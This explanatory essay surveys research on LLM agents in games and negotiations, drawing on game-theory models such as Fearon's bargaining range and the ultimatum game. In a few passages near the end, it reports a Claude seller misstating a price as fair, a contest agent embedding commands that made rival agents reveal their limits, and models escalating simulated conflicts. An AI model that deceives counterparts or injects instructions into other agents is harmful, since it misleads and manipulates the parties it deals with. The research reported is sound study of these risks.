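*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which mutual distrust did not last. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro acted as rival firms. In each round, each firm chose an output x and earned x × (15 − total output). In equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25 a round, but if both produce only 3.75, each earns 28.1.

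Both agents started with an output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4 and earned 24, while its rival earned 30. It then cut further, its rival cut to 4, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. The first cut lost that agent one point, but it later gained each agent about three points a round. When the researchers forced one firm to raise its output to 5.625, the other raised its output to 5. The other firm returned to 3.75 after the researchers made the first cut back to 2.5. Cooperation broke down as the end of the game approached.

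The prompt may have helped the agents, since the one Yao and colleagues print for a related bidding game tells agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. When the prompt asked the agents only to maximize their total earnings, they changed their moves very slowly. The researchers also inferred trust from the agents' outputs and written reasoning, without asking for forecasts. In larger groups where each agent saw only the total output, cooperation failed and the agents behaved erratically. An agent can calculate its earnings from the total but can't tell who made a concession, so it has little basis for revising its forecast of any particular rival.

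### What each error costs

The prisoner's dilemma from the DeepSeek experiment gives a way to compare the two errors. With a 70% chance of another round, a game lasts 3.3 rounds on average, and a player can expect these totals:

| Player's strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperate first, then copy the opponent | 2.3 | 10 |

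A player who keeps cooperating with a defector loses 3.3 points, and one who always defects against a tit-for-tat opponent loses 2.7. A player who starts by cooperating and then responds to what the opponent does loses one point against a defector and nothing against tit for tat. This strategy is better than constant defection whenever the chance of facing tit for tat rather than a defector is above 27%.

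Experience corrects misplaced trust quickly, because the player sees the defection in the first round. A player who expects defection has to give up a point to find out whether that is wrong. Once both sides are defecting, carrying on earns an expected 3.3 points. Cooperating once, and then defecting while waiting for the reply, leads to 2.3 against a true defector and 6.9 against tit for tat. If p is the probability of tit for tat, the test is worthwhile when

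6.9p + 2.3(1 − p) > 3.3,

or when p is above about 22%. In the last ten rounds, the DeepSeek model gave tit for tat an average probability of 43%, which would easily justify a test. But the average combines games in which it was confident of tit for tat with games in which it had nearly ruled it out. In those games, testing looked like a waste of a point, so the model's overconfidence lost it cooperation that one move could have restored.

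Which error is worse depends on the game. If the chance of another round were below one in three, restoring steady cooperation wouldn't be worthwhile even with an opponent known to play tit-for-tat. In the collective-risk game at 90% risk, relying on one partner who drops out reduces a player's expected payoff from 20 units to 2, so misplaced trust is much worse in that game.

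## Bargaining agents that misjudge how far the other side will concede

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who distrusted the other could test that belief by giving up one point. A negotiator can find out how far the other side will concede only by asking for more, and asking for too much may end the talks with nothing for either side.

### Why two rational sides can fail to agree

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and there should therefore be a settlement that both sides prefer. In his example, two states can either divide $100 or go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win a war with probability p, and war costs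 the two states c_A and c_B as fractions of what is at stake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this the bargaining range.

The states can miss this range when each knows something the other doesn't. If private information made both certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Or A may not know B's resolve, its willingness to bear the costs of fighting. A larger demand then gets A more if B gives in, but makes war more likely. Fearon shows that unless war is very costly for A, A's best demand carries some risk of war.

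The failure comes from B's incentive to bluff as well as A's ignorance of whether B would fight. If A asked B and demanded less whenever B said yes, B would say yes whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from the answer. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings had little effect in Berlin.

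A threat is more convincing if a less determined state would not want to make it. Mobilising an army can make a threat more convincing because it creates a real risk of war, which a bluffing state would be more reluctant to take. A rational state may therefore raise the risk of war to show that it isn't bluffing.

### One demand and two ways to get it wrong

A small model based on the ultimatum game shows what a wrong forecast costs. The proposer demands a share x of a pie of size 1. The responder accepts if the remainder, 1 − x, covers a private minimum, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and R. Otherwise the proposer gets nothing. When 1 − x is below R, the chance of acceptance is (1 − x)/R, and the proposer expects

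x(1 − x)/R.

This is largest when x is 0.5. If R is below 0.5, the proposer does best to demand 1 − R, the largest demand that every responder will accept.

| True R | R the proposer believes | Demand | Responders who refuse | Proposer's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 in 6 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 in 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | None | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | None | 0.50 |

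A proposer that overestimates how far the other side will concede loses 0.15 on average, and one that underestimates it loses 0.30. At the junction, by contrast, an agent could lose far more by overestimating than by underestimating.

The 0.30 that the timid proposer loses goes to the responder, so it doesn't reduce the two sides' combined gain, whereas a refusal wastes what both could have gained. If the private minimum is what the responder could get elsewhere, the bold mistake cuts the responder's average gain from 0.21 to 0.03, and the two sides together lose about 0.33. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that bargain on behalf of firms, between transferring value to the other side and destroying it, for example through delay.

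The bold mistake also becomes more serious if a refusal does the proposer actual harm. Once that harm exceeds 0.4 of the pie, the bold mistake is the worse of the two even for the proposer. Failing to agree on the price of a chair wastes a few minutes, but a failed ultimatum between states can do more harm than the thing in dispute is worth.

Overconfidence leads to refusals even without bias. When R is 0.6, the average minimum is 0.3. A proposer that is certain the minimum is 0.3 will demand 0.7, and half of responders will refuse.

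A proposer can be refused even when it has correctly judged how likely the other side is to accept. With R at 0.6, everyone would accept a demand of 0.4. The calibrated proposer demands 0.5 instead, which carries a one-in-six chance of getting nothing but earns 0.417 on average, 0.017 more than demanding 0.4.

### Warm agents, dominant agents and stronger models

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. A second model scored each set of instructions for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and dominance (such as assertiveness and a focus on self-interest).

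Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less in each one. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, the extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal, and dominance apparently made no clear difference to how often they reached one. In the simple model, a tougher demand should lead to more refusals. Dominant agents may have avoided these refusals because they also asked more direct questions, and the answers could have shown them how much they could demand.

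The agent with the best overall results reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the contest. Its instructions told it to set a walkaway price and consider the other side's priorities before starting. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared negotiating styles, not forecasts, and the people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend and could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was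 $12.

In one case, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let the buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku's sale resembles the timid mistake in the model, because the deal went through and the seller's loss was the buyer's gain. The people whose agents did worse didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Timid mistakes are hard to notice and correct because an acceptance doesn't show negotiators how much more they could have had, whereas a refusal shows them that they asked for too much.

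Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on prices once the researchers controlled for the higher asking prices those employees had set. The result doesn't contradict the contest's finding about dominance, since a few hundred deals could easily be too few to detect a modest effect.

### Haggling over a hidden limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) controlled what each agent knew. Two copies of the same model haggled over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller had a minimum. In each round, both named a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's offer reached the seller's. If they had not agreed after six rounds, neither got anything. In some trials, one agent knew its opponent's limit, while the opponent knew only the range in which the first agent's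 limit lay.

The five models reached deals in 97.5% to 100% of trials. Theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gains from trade, but the uninformed side took most of them:

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller is informed | Seller's share when only the buyer is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
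| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. These openings helped them because they could retreat in later rounds, while the informed agents bargained softly and settled for less. In the single-offer model, the same openings would have ended the negotiation. An opening price is also a tactic, so it doesn't show what the agent expected the other side to accept.

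The design made agreement easy. For rice, the seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so both sides could always accept $2.10. The uninformed agents also knew the other side's range. Fearon's states know that some settlement would suit them both, but they don't know of a particular one that is sure to. The high deal rates are therefore weak evidence about harder negotiations.

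In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models bargain with a programmed opponent and estimate its price limit, urgency and aggressiveness. In some cases, no deal could satisfy both sides. The strongest models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained and how well calibrated their estimates were. To find out why an agent did badly, Zhang and colleagues first gave it the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, and then the true values. If neither improved its results, the problem was in how it bargained.

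*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents given information about the other side's preferences judged those preferences fairly well, with an accuracy score above roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. But the final price depended strongly on the first price named and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. GPT-4o's moves in one-shot games had also failed to match its forecasts.

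Training agents to maximise profit can make them demand too much. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, this way. In one version, a trained seller pushed the average price above an untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals after training, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of what was available. The model earned nothing from missed deals during training, which should have limited its demands, but evidently not enough.

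### Conflict and commitment

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, counts any outcome between agents with partly overlapping aims as conflict if someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. This includes missed sales as well as wars, but not a timid proposer's overly generous offer. The report argues that more capable AI may not prevent bargaining failures, because these failures come from the incentives each side faces rather than a lack of skill. In the model, even a perfectly calibrated proposer loses one deal in six when R is 0.6, which supports this argument.

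The report also warns that a negotiating agent could become catastrophically overconfident if it trains against opponents whose tactics are too similar. The equivalent in the model would be a proposer that practised on responders with an R of 0.2 and then met responders with an R of 0.6.

Much of the report concerns commitment, in which an agent makes itself unable to back down or sets a penalty for itself if it does. Commitments can build trust. For example, an AI system might bind itself to erase a secret after using it, which a person can't reliably do. But an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and several agents may race to commit first.

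Suppose two agents can each commit to demanding 0.7 of a pie or stay flexible. Two flexible agents get half each, and a flexible agent gives way to a committed one and gets 0.3. If both commit, neither gets anything. If q is the chance that the other agent stays flexible, committing is better when

0.7q > 0.5q + 0.3(1 − q),

or when q is above 60%. This is Chicken again. If a breakdown also costs each side as much as the whole pie is worth, the threshold rises to 87%. An agent that overestimates q will commit when it shouldn't, and by the time it discovers the mistake it can no longer retreat.

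The report's historical cases show the danger of removing human judgment, but they don't involve AI agents bargaining. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Two British airmen died in 2003 when a US air-defence system, running automatically, fired on their aircraft. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

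In one simulation, language models controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some extent, even from a neutral start, but escalation alone doesn't show that a model expected its rivals to back down.

The losses that researchers have measured in bargaining are much smaller, amounting to a few dollars on second-hand goods and some missed deals in simulations. Extortion between AI agents, commitment races and wars caused by an AI negotiator's misjudgment are predictions. Theory gives good reasons to take them seriously, and people have made comparable mistakes, but these experiments don't show how likely such disasters are.

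### Could the two sides reveal their limits?

AI agents can exchange a lot of information quickly, but just telling each other what they would accept runs into Fearon's problem. In the model, if the proposer believed whatever minimum the responder stated, a responder with a minimum of 0.1 would get 0.1 by being honest and 0.6 by claiming to need 0.6, so every responder would claim 0.6.

Language models already mislead in this way. In one of the grocery negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. Agents can also do worse by disclosing their positions. The agent that claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' contest did so by embedding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal theirs.

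Negotiations would go better if responders could prove their minimum instead of just stating it, and the proposer then offered slightly more than that. With R at 0.6 and a usual demand of 0.5, responders who needed more than half would prove it, and the rest would stay silent and accept half. Every negotiation would end in a deal, and nobody would be worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a related proposal, in which agents reveal private information only if doing so is guaranteed not to leave them worse off. It suggests that AI systems could do this more easily than people, partly because they consist of code that other machines can read.

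Some limits are hard to prove, however. A firm can prove its costs with an invoice, but it has no document that proves how long it would hold out. Proof can also destroy an advantage. Fearon describes how, before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies. Sharing it might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but would presumably also have helped Russia prepare. Proof also doesn't correct a timid mistake, because a responder who is getting more than expected has no reason to reveal its limit.

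The two sides could instead confide in a neutral intermediary. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed new terms, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. People may be more open at that stage because their secrets, such as a buyer's urgent deadline, can no longer affect the price. Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier auction experiment in which suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 94% of the time after winning the contract, but only 42% of the time before the auction.

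The new proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. They improved deals that people had already made, so they could not help pairs whose hidden limits had prevented a deal. Bringing in the intermediary earlier would restore the incentive to exaggerate, because anything the parties told it could then affect the price. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that a mediator's presence does not by itself give rational parties a reason to disclose what they know.
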